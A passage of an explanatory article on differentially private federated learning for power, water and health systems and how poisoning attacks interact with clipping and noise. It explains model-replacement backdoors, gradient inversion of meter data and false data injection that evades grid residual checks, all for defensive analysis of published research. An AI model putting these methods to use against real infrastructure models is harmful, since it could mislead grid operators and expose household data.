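# Differentially Private Federated Learning and Its Vulnerability to Poisoning in Critical Infrastructure

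## How federated training with differential privacy works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only its changes to the model, which the server combines to improve the shared model. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record or participant. In machine learning, engineers usually enforce this limit by capping the size of each contribution and then adding random noise. Researchers have combined the two methods for tasks such as forecasting household electricity demand, where the data is private and other decisions about the grid depend on the model.

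The server never inspects the clients' data, so a dishonest client can poison the model by sending false contributions. The size limit and noise that protect honest clients also affect the attacker's contributions and any test the server runs to detect them. How much they do so depends on who adds the noise and whether the privacy guarantee covers one record or a whole household.

### One round of federated averaging

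In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They designed it for mobile phones, but it also suits smart electricity meters well. Briggs, Fan and Andras (2021), in *Federated Learning for Short-term Residential Load Forecasting*, applied it to 100 London households, training a neural network to predict a home's consumption in a given hour from the previous 6, 12 or 24 hours.

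Take a model of that kind, with a utility running the server and one meter per home as the client. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps. First the server selects some of the meters that are online. It then sends each of them the current model, a list w of thousands or millions of numbers (the parameters). Third, each meter trains. It takes a small batch of its own past readings, works out the gradient (the direction in which the forecast error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this until it has gone through its readings an agreed number of times. Meter k now holds slightly different parameters, w_k, and its update is the difference u_k = w_k − w. In the fourth step the server collects the updates and averages them, giving more weight to meters with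 more data:

average update = Σ (n_k / n) · u_k

Here n_k is the number of training examples on meter k, and n is the total. Finally, the server adds the average to w, and the next round starts from the result.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained networks gives a good one, using two digit-recognition networks that were each trained on their own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same parameters w. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than sending one gradient per round.

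Federations vary widely in size. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" systems from "cross-silo" systems. Cross-device systems, which household meters resemble, have up to ten billion phones or sensors, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. In cross-silo systems, which are closer to a consortium of utilities, 2 to 100 organisations take part in most rounds. Clients' data also differ. Electricity use peaks at different hours and very different levels from home to home, so in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, Rahman, Moriano and Khan (2025) fit a personalised model to each meter.

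### What an update gives away

Briggs and colleagues point out that fine-grained household consumption data can reveal when people are at home, what their habits are and which appliances they run. In one London home in their data, consumption was low on one evening and high on the others that week, which suggests that the occupants were out that evening.

Keeping the readings on the meter removes the central database, but the updates still depend on the readings. McMahan and colleagues noted in an early footnote that if a language model has one input per word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words that person typed. In membership inference, an attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, note that uneven data across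 clients makes this easier, and household load data is very uneven.

Gradient inversion goes further and reconstructs the records. The attacker, typically someone who runs the server faithfully but wants to read the data, starts from made-up readings, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, built such an attack for load forecasting. Part of it needs no search at all. Suppose a client trains on a single example and the last layer of the network computes Wx + b, with N outputs, as its forecast of the true values y. Under squared error, the gradient for b is

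∇b = (2/N)(Wx + b − y)

and the gradient for W is ∇b multiplied by xᵀ. Dividing a row of the second by the matching non-zero entry of the first gives x, and y follows by rearranging. The attacker has recovered the readings that the model was supposed to predict.

Meijer and colleagues tested reconstruction on half-hourly London meter data, with one day as input and the next as target. They used a percentage-type error that is 0 for a perfect copy and rises above 1 for failed attempts. The error was below 0.0001 for both days against a simple convolutional network, and about 0.19 for the input day and 0.11 for the target day against a more complex temporal network. In a reduced version of the attack on the temporal network, larger batches raised the input-day error from 0.21 with one example per batch to 0.28 with two and 0.78 with four. The setting favours the attacker, who sees each client's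 gradient from a single training step and has similar data to practise on. Larger batches and several local steps should make reconstruction harder, but they don't provide a guarantee, as differential privacy does.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with noise in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

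Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome that has a 1% chance without a given record has at most about a 2.7% chance, plus δ, when the record is included. δ allows for rare outcomes in which the e^ε limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

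The privacy guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an attacker who controls all the rest of the training data.

### Clipping, noise and DP-SGD

To meet the definition, a designer first needs to know the sensitivity of the computation: the greatest distance its output can move when one record changes. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so the designer imposes one by clipping. If a gradient g is longer than a bound C, the procedure scales it down to length C:

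clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping leaves short gradients unchanged and shortens long ones without changing their direction. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that each record's gradient must be clipped before averaging. Clipping only the average would not limit any single record's share of it.

The Gaussian mechanism then adds an independent random number to every coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For sensitivity C, the classical choice is

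σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's likelihood with the record to its likelihood without it. For Gaussian noise, this loss is normally distributed with mean C²/(2σ²) and variance C²/σ². With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula gives σ ≈ 4.84C, so the loss has a mean of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.21. The probability of a loss above 1 is then roughly one in a million, while δ allows one in 100,000, so the formula adds more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition, under which about 3.73C is enough here. They also point out that the classical theorem covers only ε below 1 and that its 1/ε scaling cannot hold for arbitrarily large ε.

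DP-SGD, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, adds clipping and noise to ordinary training. Each step draws a random sample of records, computes a gradient for each record, clips each gradient to a maximum norm of C, sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the expected sample size and updates the parameters. Some papers define σ as the standard deviation of the noise, which already includes C, and others define it as a multiple of C, so the same value of σ can mean very different amounts of noise. Here σ is always the standard deviation.

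### Spending the budget

Training a model takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. Random sampling reduces the privacy loss, because a record with only a 1% chance of being used in a step loses correspondingly less privacy in that step. The remaining problem is to add up the losses across steps without overstating the total.

Older composition theorems work from the (ε, δ) of each step and give loose totals. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which keeps more information by tracking the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss) for a range of values of λ. These logarithms add from step to step, and the accountant converts the sum into a single (ε, δ) at the end. With noise of 4C, 1% of the data per step, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, it gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run. Because ε depends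 on the accounting method, values from different papers are not comparable unless one knows how each was computed. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes later accountants that extend the method to other kinds of noise.

The privacy accounting does not depend on the clipping bound C. *Lap2* (2026) notes that DP-SGD does its accounting on the ratio of noise to C, then multiplies that ratio by C to set the noise. Halving C therefore halves the noise and leaves ε unchanged, but it also removes more of the signal from honest clients' updates.

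### Who adds the noise, and whom it protects

Under central differential privacy, clients send unmodified updates to the server, which clips them, combines them and adds noise once. This protects clients against people who later use or steal the model, but clients must trust whoever runs the server. Under local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so even the server's operator sees only a noisy version, but accuracy falls sharply. Avent and colleagues note that successful local deployments have involved very large numbers of clients and reports, up to a billion at the social-media company Snap. They also describe a compromise in which each client adds a little noise and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

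The designer must also choose what counts as "one record" in the definition. Sample-level privacy protects one training example, while client-level privacy protects everything a client contributes, so neighbouring datasets differ by all of one client's data, such as a whole household's. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) built the client-level version of federated averaging in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. The procedure picks each client independently with a fixed probability, clips its entire update, and adds Gaussian noise to the average. Using text from 763,430 people, they matched the accuracy of ordinary training (about 17.5% of next words right) at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. To do so, they had to process data from 5,000 people per round instead of 100 and use roughly 60 times the computation.

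This result depends on a large population. With a million clients, noise equal to the sensitivity and 1,000 clients per round, ε is 1.28 after 1,000 rounds. With 10,000 clients per round, ε is 3.06 after 1,000 rounds and 187 after a million, which is effectively no protection. A dozen utilities that all train in every round are at the least private end of this range because they gain no privacy from sampling.

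The two levels give very different protection for meter data. Briggs and colleagues cut each household's history into rolling windows, so with 24-hour windows a single hourly reading appears in 25 training examples, once as the value to predict and 24 times as input. Sample-level privacy at ε = 1 protects only one of those examples, which may not cover what the resident cares about. The general bound for groups of records gives ε = 25 for the reading itself and a far larger value for the household's daily routine.

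Local noise is often combined with sample-level protection, which is confusing because the strict definition of local privacy compares any two datasets a client might hold. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination. Each client runs DP-SGD on its own records and sends the noisy result to a server that it does not fully trust, as under local privacy, but the privacy guarantee covers only single records.

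### How long the noise is

To compare these arrangements, suppose 100 equally weighted clients train a small model with 10,000 parameters, using ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, and a clipping bound C on each client's whole update. The classical formula gives noise with a standard deviation of σ ≈ 4.84C per parameter. A random vector with d independent entries of standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√d. Since √10,000 = 100, one client's noise is about 484C long, while its true update is at most C long.

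The total length also reveals little about the true update. It varies by about 3C from one draw of the noise to the next, while adding the true update typically shifts it by about 0.01C.

Averaging reduces local noise because the clients' independent noise partly cancels. Over 100 clients, the length of the local noise falls by a factor of √100, to about 48C. Central noise is added only once, to the sum, with a length of 484C, so dividing by 100 leaves about 4.8C. The average of the true updates is at most C long, and shorter if the clients' updates differ.

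| Arrangement | Noise in one client's update | Noise in the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, sensitivity C | 484C | 48C |
| Local, sensitivity 2C | 969C | 97C |
| Central, sensitivity C | none | 4.8C |

The middle row follows from the strict definition of local privacy. Two datasets could produce updates of length C in exactly opposite directions. These updates are 2C apart, so the noise has to double. Balle and Wang's exact calibration would reduce every figure by slightly less than a quarter, which does not change the overall conclusion.

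Central noise shrinks to the size of the largest possible update with about 484 clients, while local noise needs about 235,000. A national meter fleet could have that many clients, but a group of substations could not. Sample-level noise is much smaller. If each client uses the same privacy budget for one DP-SGD step over 100 examples, its noise is 4.8C before any averaging between clients, because the client has already divided the noise by 100 locally.

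These figures are for one round. If every client takes part in each of 100 rounds and the total is to stay at ε = 1, the noise in each round must be ten times as long. This increase exactly offsets the advantage that true updates pointing the same way every round would have over noise that partly cancels. Under central privacy, the true updates can add up to at most 100C, while the accumulated noise is about 484C. More clients, sampling, a smaller model or a larger ε can reduce the problem, and published experiments often use a larger ε.

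### Poisoning and where the attacker stands

An attacker can poison either the data or the update. Data poisoning changes what a client trains on, for example by altering stored readings or swapping labels, without changing the training program. Model poisoning changes the update itself, so the attacker can send any vector. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because false data reaches the server as a false update. Avent and colleagues suspected that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof.

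An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general. Its extreme form is the Byzantine attack, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a differentially private scheme for smart meters designed with such attacks in mind. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy intact and makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of such inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The two goals can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger appears in most inputs is effectively an untargeted attack.

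The attacker's position decides which of these are possible:

- At a client, the attacker receives the current model in every round the client joins, and can falsify its data or its update. Under central privacy the server still clips whatever arrives. Under local privacy the clipping and the noise are in the attacker's own hands.
- On the communication link, the attacker can alter updates in transit if nothing authenticates them, and can read them if nothing encrypts them. Local noise limits what an eavesdropper learns about the client's data, and central noise comes too late to help.
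- At the server, the attacker can change the shared model directly and has no need to poison it through a client. Central privacy offers no protection here, because the server holds the updates before any noise goes in.

Most research on poisoning concerns the first position, where the influence of one bad client depends on the federation. A compromised phone among millions may take part in training once or not at all, while a compromised utility among ten takes part in every round and can observe how the shared model changes before choosing its next update.

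## Where power, water and other critical systems would use it

Researchers have proposed federated learning for almost every stage of electricity supply. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) surveys the proposals from the power station to the home. Solar producers could jointly train output forecasts, network operators could train detectors for faults and falsified measurements, and household meters could train models that predict demand or flag theft. The harm a corrupted model could do depends on what it is used to decide and on what else would have to fail before anyone lost money or power.

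### Load forecasting

In load forecasting, the clients are usually household meters. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) proposes this for microgrids, small networks that can often run on their own. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), the clients are charging stations or individual electric vehicles.

According to *Secure Federated Learning for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Delgado Fernandez, Potenciano Menci and colleagues, 2021), system operators need short-term load forecasts to decide which power stations to run over the coming hours (unit commitment). Suppliers use them to match the energy they buy to what their customers will consume. A supplier that buys too much or too little pays imbalance charges, which eventually raise household bills.

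A poisoned shared model can bias every home's forecast in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a supplier serves 100,000 homes that each draw 1 kilowatt on average, and an honest model misjudges each home by about 0.5 kilowatts. If those errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the supplier's total forecast is off by about 0.16 megawatts out of 100. A poisoned model that forecasts every home 5% too low is far more accurate for any single home, but it leaves the supplier 5 megawatts short. Weather also pushes honest errors in the same direction, so the real difference is smaller. If each missing megawatt-hour costs €20 more than energy bought in advance, this bias costs about €880,000 a year.

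The supplier would probably notice a constant bias within days or weeks by comparing its forecasts with metered totals. Errors confined to a few peak hours would take longer to find.

Power cuts are much less likely. Grid operators usually forecast total demand separately, from weather and past totals. They also hold reserves of generators and batteries that can respond within seconds or minutes, typically enough to cover the sudden loss of the largest power station. If the reserves run out, relays automatically disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. A national reserve of hundreds of megawatts can easily cover an error of 5 megawatts, but a microgrid has much less to spare. *DER Forecast using Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) points out that operators of local distribution networks have very few measurements, so they have little to check a forecast against.

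### Detecting false data

Control rooms rely on state estimation, which infers the condition of the whole network from incomplete and slightly inaccurate measurements. In a linear approximation, the measurements are y = Hv + noise, where the matrix H describes the network and the unknown state v lists the voltage magnitude and angle at each junction. The software finds the best-fitting state v̂ and checks the residual, r = y − Hv̂. If ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold, it treats some measurements as bad data and removes them.

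Uddin, Rahman and Nguyen (2024), in *False Data Injection Attack Detection in Edge-based Smart Metering Networks*, restate a known gap in this check. An attacker who adds Hc to the measurements, for some chosen error c, shifts the estimated state to v̂ + c. The new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(v̂ + c) = y − Hv̂

which is the same as before. The standard safeguard therefore misses a well-constructed false data injection, and operators would turn to a trained detector for exactly these cases.

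In Uddin and colleagues' scheme, each client is an edge server responsible for a group of meters, and the grid operator combines the servers' models. On a simulated IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test network, a neural network trained without collaboration levelled off at about 69% accuracy, while the federated version with ten clients reached almost 90%. Differential privacy is only an optional step in the algorithm.

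To cause damage, an attacker who has poisoned such a detector must also falsify measurements, which the corrupted model then accepts. An operator who wrongly believes that a line is lightly loaded may schedule more power across it than it can carry. Protection relays measure the current locally, so they disconnect an overloaded line even when the control room has false readings. This protects the line but pushes its power onto neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Zhang and colleagues add that relays and breakers are often digital and controlled by the central monitoring station, so the same intruder might reach both the measurements and the protection.

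A corrupted detector could also raise false alarms until staff stop trusting it or switch it off.

### Theft and intrusion

Energy-theft detection uses consumption patterns to decide which customers a utility should investigate. A household that steals energy has a direct motive to poison the model so that it misses the theft, and it also has physical access to the client. Zhang and colleagues list twelve smart-grid studies by type of attack, and the four that explicitly address poisoning all concern theft detection.

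Errors in detecting electricity theft have mainly financial consequences. If the model misses thefts, other customers cover the lost revenue, and if it flags an honest household, the utility may wrongly accuse that household. Inspectors check the model's findings before the utility imposes any penalty. The utility can also meter the transformer that supplies a street and compare the total with the sum of the household readings, which doesn't depend on the model.

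Intrusion detectors look for attacks on the computers themselves. In *FL-DPCSA*, Kumar, Elicherla and colleagues (2025) train one across smart meters to recognise cache side-channel attacks, in which a malicious program times a processor's memory accesses to infer secrets such as encryption keys. The detector outputs an alert. If it misses an attack, the intruder gains time but must still get past authentication and network barriers to reach the equipment that switches power. For a single home, there may be few such barriers, because many smart meters contain a remote disconnect switch.

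### Models closer to the controls

Other proposed models would run closer to the equipment. Zhang and colleagues describe Liu and Wu's voltage-control scheme, in which the inverters of solar panels and other renewable sources each run a neural network and periodically combine what the networks have learned into a shared model. If that model were corrupted, many inverters could push the voltage the wrong way at once, before an operator could react. Excess voltage can damage grid equipment and burn out household appliances. The scheme needs automatic safeguards, such as fixed limits in each inverter and relays that disconnect it when the voltage leaves the permitted range.

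Dynamic security assessment, which predicts whether the grid would remain stable after a fault, lies between forecasting and control. A model that overestimates stability could lead operators to run the system too close to its limits. The error would do no harm until a fault occurred, when reserves and relays would have to handle a situation the operators had thought safe. Zhang and colleagues cite one federated scheme for this task, by Ren and colleagues, that includes differential privacy.

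Water utilities could use demand forecasts in much the same way, to decide when to pump and how full to keep their reservoirs. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) cites smart-water-meter readings alongside electricity data. A grid must balance supply and demand from second to second, but stored water gives utilities hours to correct a bad forecast. A missed intrusion into pumps or chemical dosing could still endanger health.

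In public health, *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues, 2025) treats counties as clients and forecasts local infections. A corrupted forecast could delay protective measures or trigger unnecessary ones, although health officials would still make the decision.

### What privacy noise costs in accuracy

In *Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures*, Mercier, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure how much differentially private training reduces model performance on infrastructure data. They trained the same small neural network with and without DP-SGD on each of 16 public time-series datasets from sectors such as energy, transport and health. They scored the results by weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false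 alarms and gives common classes more weight.

Researchers have also tried DP-SGD in a federated ensemble, where each client trains its own model and the group combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters.

| Dataset | No privacy | DP-SGD | Ensemble of 4 clients | Ensemble with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (anomaly detection) | 92.80 | 91.06 | 93.11 | 91.36 |
| ElectricDevices (appliance type) | 64.01 | 52.71 | 65.90 | 55.39 |
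| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 93.37 | 89.58 | 92.70 | 89.52 |
| Crop (crop type) | 75.16 | 48.70 | 72.14 | 62.99 |
| Average of all 16 | 87.77 | 75.76 | 85.45 | 70.34 |

The averages include two datasets on which DP-SGD did not converge. Without them, its average drop shrinks from 12 points to about 8. The results also depend on the choice of network. On FordA, one alternative network fell from 82.58 to 67.01 under DP-SGD, while another rose from 69.70 to 84.38, so a difference of a few points in the table means little.

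A bigger problem is that the federated runs had almost no formal privacy protection and still lost accuracy. Their noise had a standard deviation σ of only 0.1C. The formula for Gaussian noise, C²/(2σ²), then gives an average privacy loss of 50 each time training uses a record, and training could make up to 100 passes through the data. Random sampling offsets only a small part of this, and a guarantee of ε = 1 allows a total loss of about 1. In separate tests with more noise, the ElectricDevices score dropped sharply above 0.175C, and Mercier and colleagues judged the drop on FordA unacceptable above 0.2C. The small batches of 32 records contributed to these drops.

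Mercier and colleagues advise starting with maximum privacy and relaxing it until the model performs acceptably. For critical systems, this effectively lets the accuracy requirement set the privacy budget.

Later studies report better results, but some do not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. Delgado Fernandez and colleagues simulated residential load forecasting with differential privacy and secure aggregation, and concluded that the combination can achieve both high accuracy and near-complete privacy. Kumar and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy in detecting cache attacks with ε between 1 and 5, using household electricity recordings and simulations. Measuring the effect of the noise would require a comparison with the same detector trained without it. They also report a 4.8% drop in accuracy under attempted evasion, but this figure does not measure resistance to poisoning, because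 evasion disguises the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

Kerkouche and colleagues use client-level privacy, with each county as a client. Their forecasts for March 2022 were off by about 21% on average. They also found that the workable privacy budget depended on the phase of the epidemic. Something similar may hold for a power grid, so the accuracy loss measured in an ordinary month could be a poor guide to the loss during a heatwave.

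Some of the lost accuracy comes from federated training itself rather than from the noise. *Federated Learning-Based State Estimation for Integrated Transmission–Distribution Networks* reports a substantial gap between federated and centralised training when each client sees only part of the network. Designers accept some loss because the alternatives add heavy computing overhead. *Privacy Preserving Probabilistic Voltage Forecasting in Local Energy Communities* uses differential privacy instead of cryptographic methods, which, according to the paper, make data 100 to 10,000 times larger and computation about 100 times slower. Mercier and colleagues found that encrypted training was roughly 350 times slower on an ordinary processor. Secure aggregation adds much less overhead than either because it encrypts only the step that combines the updates.

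### Which deployments are real

Phone keyboards have used federated learning for years, but work on the power grid is still limited to simulations, laboratory tests and early pilots. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* (2025), from a US national laboratory, connected real hardware to a simulated grid to test services such as voltage control and rerouting power to restore supply. According to the paper, few researchers had investigated whether such methods were feasible for the grid.

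Sweden has come close to a federation of utilities. In AI Sweden's *Future electricity grids created with federated machine learning*, grid companies set out to spend October 2024 to October 2025 training a shared model of customers' demand. The project was meant to produce a prototype and standard load profiles for a limited number of customers. Vinnova granted it SEK 328,240 to investigate how to apply the method and what it would require, according to the funder's record, *The power grid of the future created with federated machine learning*.

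HEDGE-IoT, a larger EU project, has six pilots. By June 2025, its partners had developed two federated learning services and reported promising early tests in local energy markets and grid resilience, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The report does not link those tests to the federated services. An Austrian project is developing federated methods for solar inverters, smart meters and heat pumps, according to AIT's *Application of Machine Learning Methods on local high-resolution data*. FFG's funding record, *FLEDGED*, lists the project's term as July 2023 to June 2026.

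None of these European project descriptions mentions differential privacy. In the United States, *Keeping Data Private While Learning Together* (Kim, 2025) lists differential privacy among the techniques that Argonne National Laboratory's software supports. Kim's example forecasts electricity use in 42 buildings in three states and adds a privacy-preserving technique to the training, but his roadmap places industry-wide adoption in the long term. He asked his audience what would make utilities more willing to adopt the method.

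Utilities are adopting other kinds of AI faster. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, said in August 2026 that AI was moving rapidly from pilots to deployment across the energy sector, the American Public Power Association reported. Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026) describes a state-owned utility's plan to use AI for weather and load forecasts but does not mention federated training. A month later, an expert quoted in Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) warned that most utilities could not trace what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility would struggle to investigate a poisoned model.

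Zhang and colleagues name no poisoning incident in an operating grid, and none of these projects reports one. This is weak evidence of safety, because so few federated systems are in service and faults in AI models are hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues also found that most smart-grid studies still test attacks designed for centralised machine learning, so they released FedGridShield, an open-source toolkit with more recent attacks and defences. One of its two test datasets covers electricity theft among 200 consumers, and the other contains photographs of intact and defective generators.

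### How infrastructure differs from phone keyboards

A federation that trains a phone keyboard draws on millions of phones of many makes, while infrastructure federations tend to have either a few large clients or a great many nearly identical ones. If the clients are a few utilities, one dishonest member can strongly influence the shared model. If they are identical meters, a single flaw can affect them all. Rogerson reports in *Festival Hydro deploys Landis+Gyr grid sensing* that the Ontario utility is installing the same metering platform for all 23,000 of its customers. These meters are not part of a federation, but if they were, an attacker who exploited a flaw in their software could control most of the clients, and defences that assume an honest majority would fail.

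Utilities also expect a meter to work for well over a decade, while people replace their phones every few years and update apps automatically. Zhang and colleagues point out that grids mix old and new equipment with different communication protocols, and that many meters have little computing power. Weak hardware limits both the attacks a single hijacked meter can compute and the local training and privacy protection an uncompromised one can manage.

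Electricity demand follows strong patterns set by the time of day, the season and the weather. Anyone who knows the local climate can guess roughly what an honest forecast looks like, which helps the server spot implausible models but also helps an attacker produce plausible ones. Individual clients still differ a lot. A home with solar panels or an electric car can send an unusual update for innocent reasons, and Zhang and colleagues warn that filters may have difficulty distinguishing such updates from malicious ones.

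Rare events matter most in these systems. A keyboard that suggests the wrong word once in a thousand times is still useful, but a grid model may exist mainly to recognise one dangerous hour in several years. Ordinary accuracy figures are misleading when the event is so rare. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both normal and falsified measurements, and one measurement set in 10,000 is false. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every actual attack. Uddin and colleagues validated their detector on equal amounts of normal and compromised data, which hides this problem.

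Differential privacy makes rare events harder to learn by design. Suppose only one substation in a federation has recorded a certain fault, and a model trained without its data would have a 1% chance of learning to recognise it. Under client-level privacy with ε = 1, including the substation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ, however the model is tuned. Sample-level privacy is less restrictive if the fault left several records. With five records and the same ε, the general bound for groups allows the chance to rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so it does not limit a chance that starts at 1%. The model may then learn the fault, but the guarantee no longer hides that it happened at that substation.

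## How clipping and noise limit poisoning

Clipping and noise limit how much any one participant can change the trained model, so they should also weaken poisoning, which aims to change it a lot. Researchers have been testing how well they do this since 2018. Clipping and noise protect in different ways, and in the tests clipping often provided most of the protection. The mathematical guarantee is stronger than any test result, but it covers only a few attackers and depends on who applies the clipping and noise.

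### Capping one client's pull

Averaging alone gives no protection, because an attacker who knows that the server will divide its update by the number of clients n can multiply the update by n first. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz et al., 2019) studies this attack, known as model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model w* and sends n(w* − w), where w is the server's current model. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the average is close to w* − w, and one client can make the server's next model almost exactly w* in a single round.

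Clipping limits how much each client can affect the average. If the server shortens every update to length at most C before averaging, one client contributes at most C/n to the average and k attackers contribute at most kC/n. Replacing an honest update with a malicious one can shift the average by up to 2C/n, because the two updates may point in opposite directions. The server also has to cap the weight it gives each client, because an attacker can lie about how much data it has.

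An attacker who knows C can still train a backdoor that stays within it. Sun and colleagues tested this by having the attacker keep its scaled-up update within the bound. Each of their 3,383 clients held about 100 digits handwritten by one person. Thirty clients took part in each round, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 chosen people as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. The backdoor survived a bound of 5, but a bound of 3 stopped it with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, report that the backdoor's success rate in that experiment fell from 89% to 5%.

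*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) had earlier reported less encouraging results for client-level privacy. Its backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise because it relied on long updates. The later attack in *FTA* (2023) needs only short updates, and clipping affected it less than it affected earlier attacks.

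Clipping also does not stop an attacker from pushing the model in the same direction round after round. With C = 3 and 30 clients, an attacker who takes part in every round can move the model by 0.1 each time. A utility in a consortium of ten can take part in every round and move the model by C/10 each time.

### What the noise adds

Noise makes a small, persistent push hard to distinguish from chance. In the earlier federation of 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, suppose the server adds the noise and uses a total privacy budget of ε = 1 over 100 rounds. An attacker who pushes the same way every round moves the model by at most C in total. The accumulated noise is about 484C long but spread over 10,000 directions, so its standard deviation along the attacker's direction is about 4.8C, nearly five times the attacker's total push. Ninety-nine honest clients who agree on a direction can move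 the model by up to 99C along it, so the model can still learn a pattern that most clients share, while the noise is likely to hide one client's backdoor. However, the noise also disturbs the model in the other 9,999 directions.

Much less noise can help in practice. Sun and colleagues combined the clipping bound of 5, which had failed on its own, with a little Gaussian noise, and this weakened the backdoor without hurting overall accuracy much. They called this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to stop attacks, not to protect privacy. They give the noise as 0.025 per parameter, but call this figure the variance in one place and σ in another. If 0.025 is the standard deviation and the server adds the noise to the average of 30 updates, a client's mean privacy loss is about 22 for each round it joins, far too much for any meaningful guarantee.

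Naseri and colleagues compared these defences with full differential privacy. In their main test on handwritten digits, 2,400 clients held 100 images each, and 24 took part in each round, including one attacker. The attacker changed one corner pixel in its images from black to white and labelled them all as 0. The results are averages over five runs of 300 rounds.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
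|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping at 5 | about 90% | 37% |
| Clipping at 5 with weak noise | about 90% | 16% |
| Clipping at 3 | about 90% | 7% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 82% | 47% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 62% | 10% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 83% | 38% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 78% | 6% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central differential privacy defend better than clipping or weak noise. That is true for the looser clipping bound, but compared with clipping at 3, central differential privacy at ε = 3 lowered backdoor success by one percentage point and accuracy by about twelve. With ε around 8, full differential privacy did no better than clipping at 5.

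Noise helps when the clipping bound is loose. Weak noise cut backdoor success from 37% to 16% on the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut success from 26% to 14% with a bound of 10. A utility concerned only with poisoning should therefore try a tighter bound before adding more noise.

A utility that also wants privacy cannot rely on clipping or weak noise alone. In a separate test with four clients, Naseri and colleagues measured membership inference by a malicious client. The client was right 75% of the time with no defence, 74% with clipping and 71% with weak noise. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Local and central differential privacy lowered the client's accuracy to 55% and 52%, respectively.

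Some of the other results look better than they are. When the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, central privacy at ε = 2.2 cut backdoor success from 95% to about 15%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from about 80% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The protection also weakened with more attackers. When 10 of 100 clients were malicious and all 100 joined every round, central privacy at ε = 3 left backdoor success on the digits at 20%.

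### How far k attackers can shift the outcome

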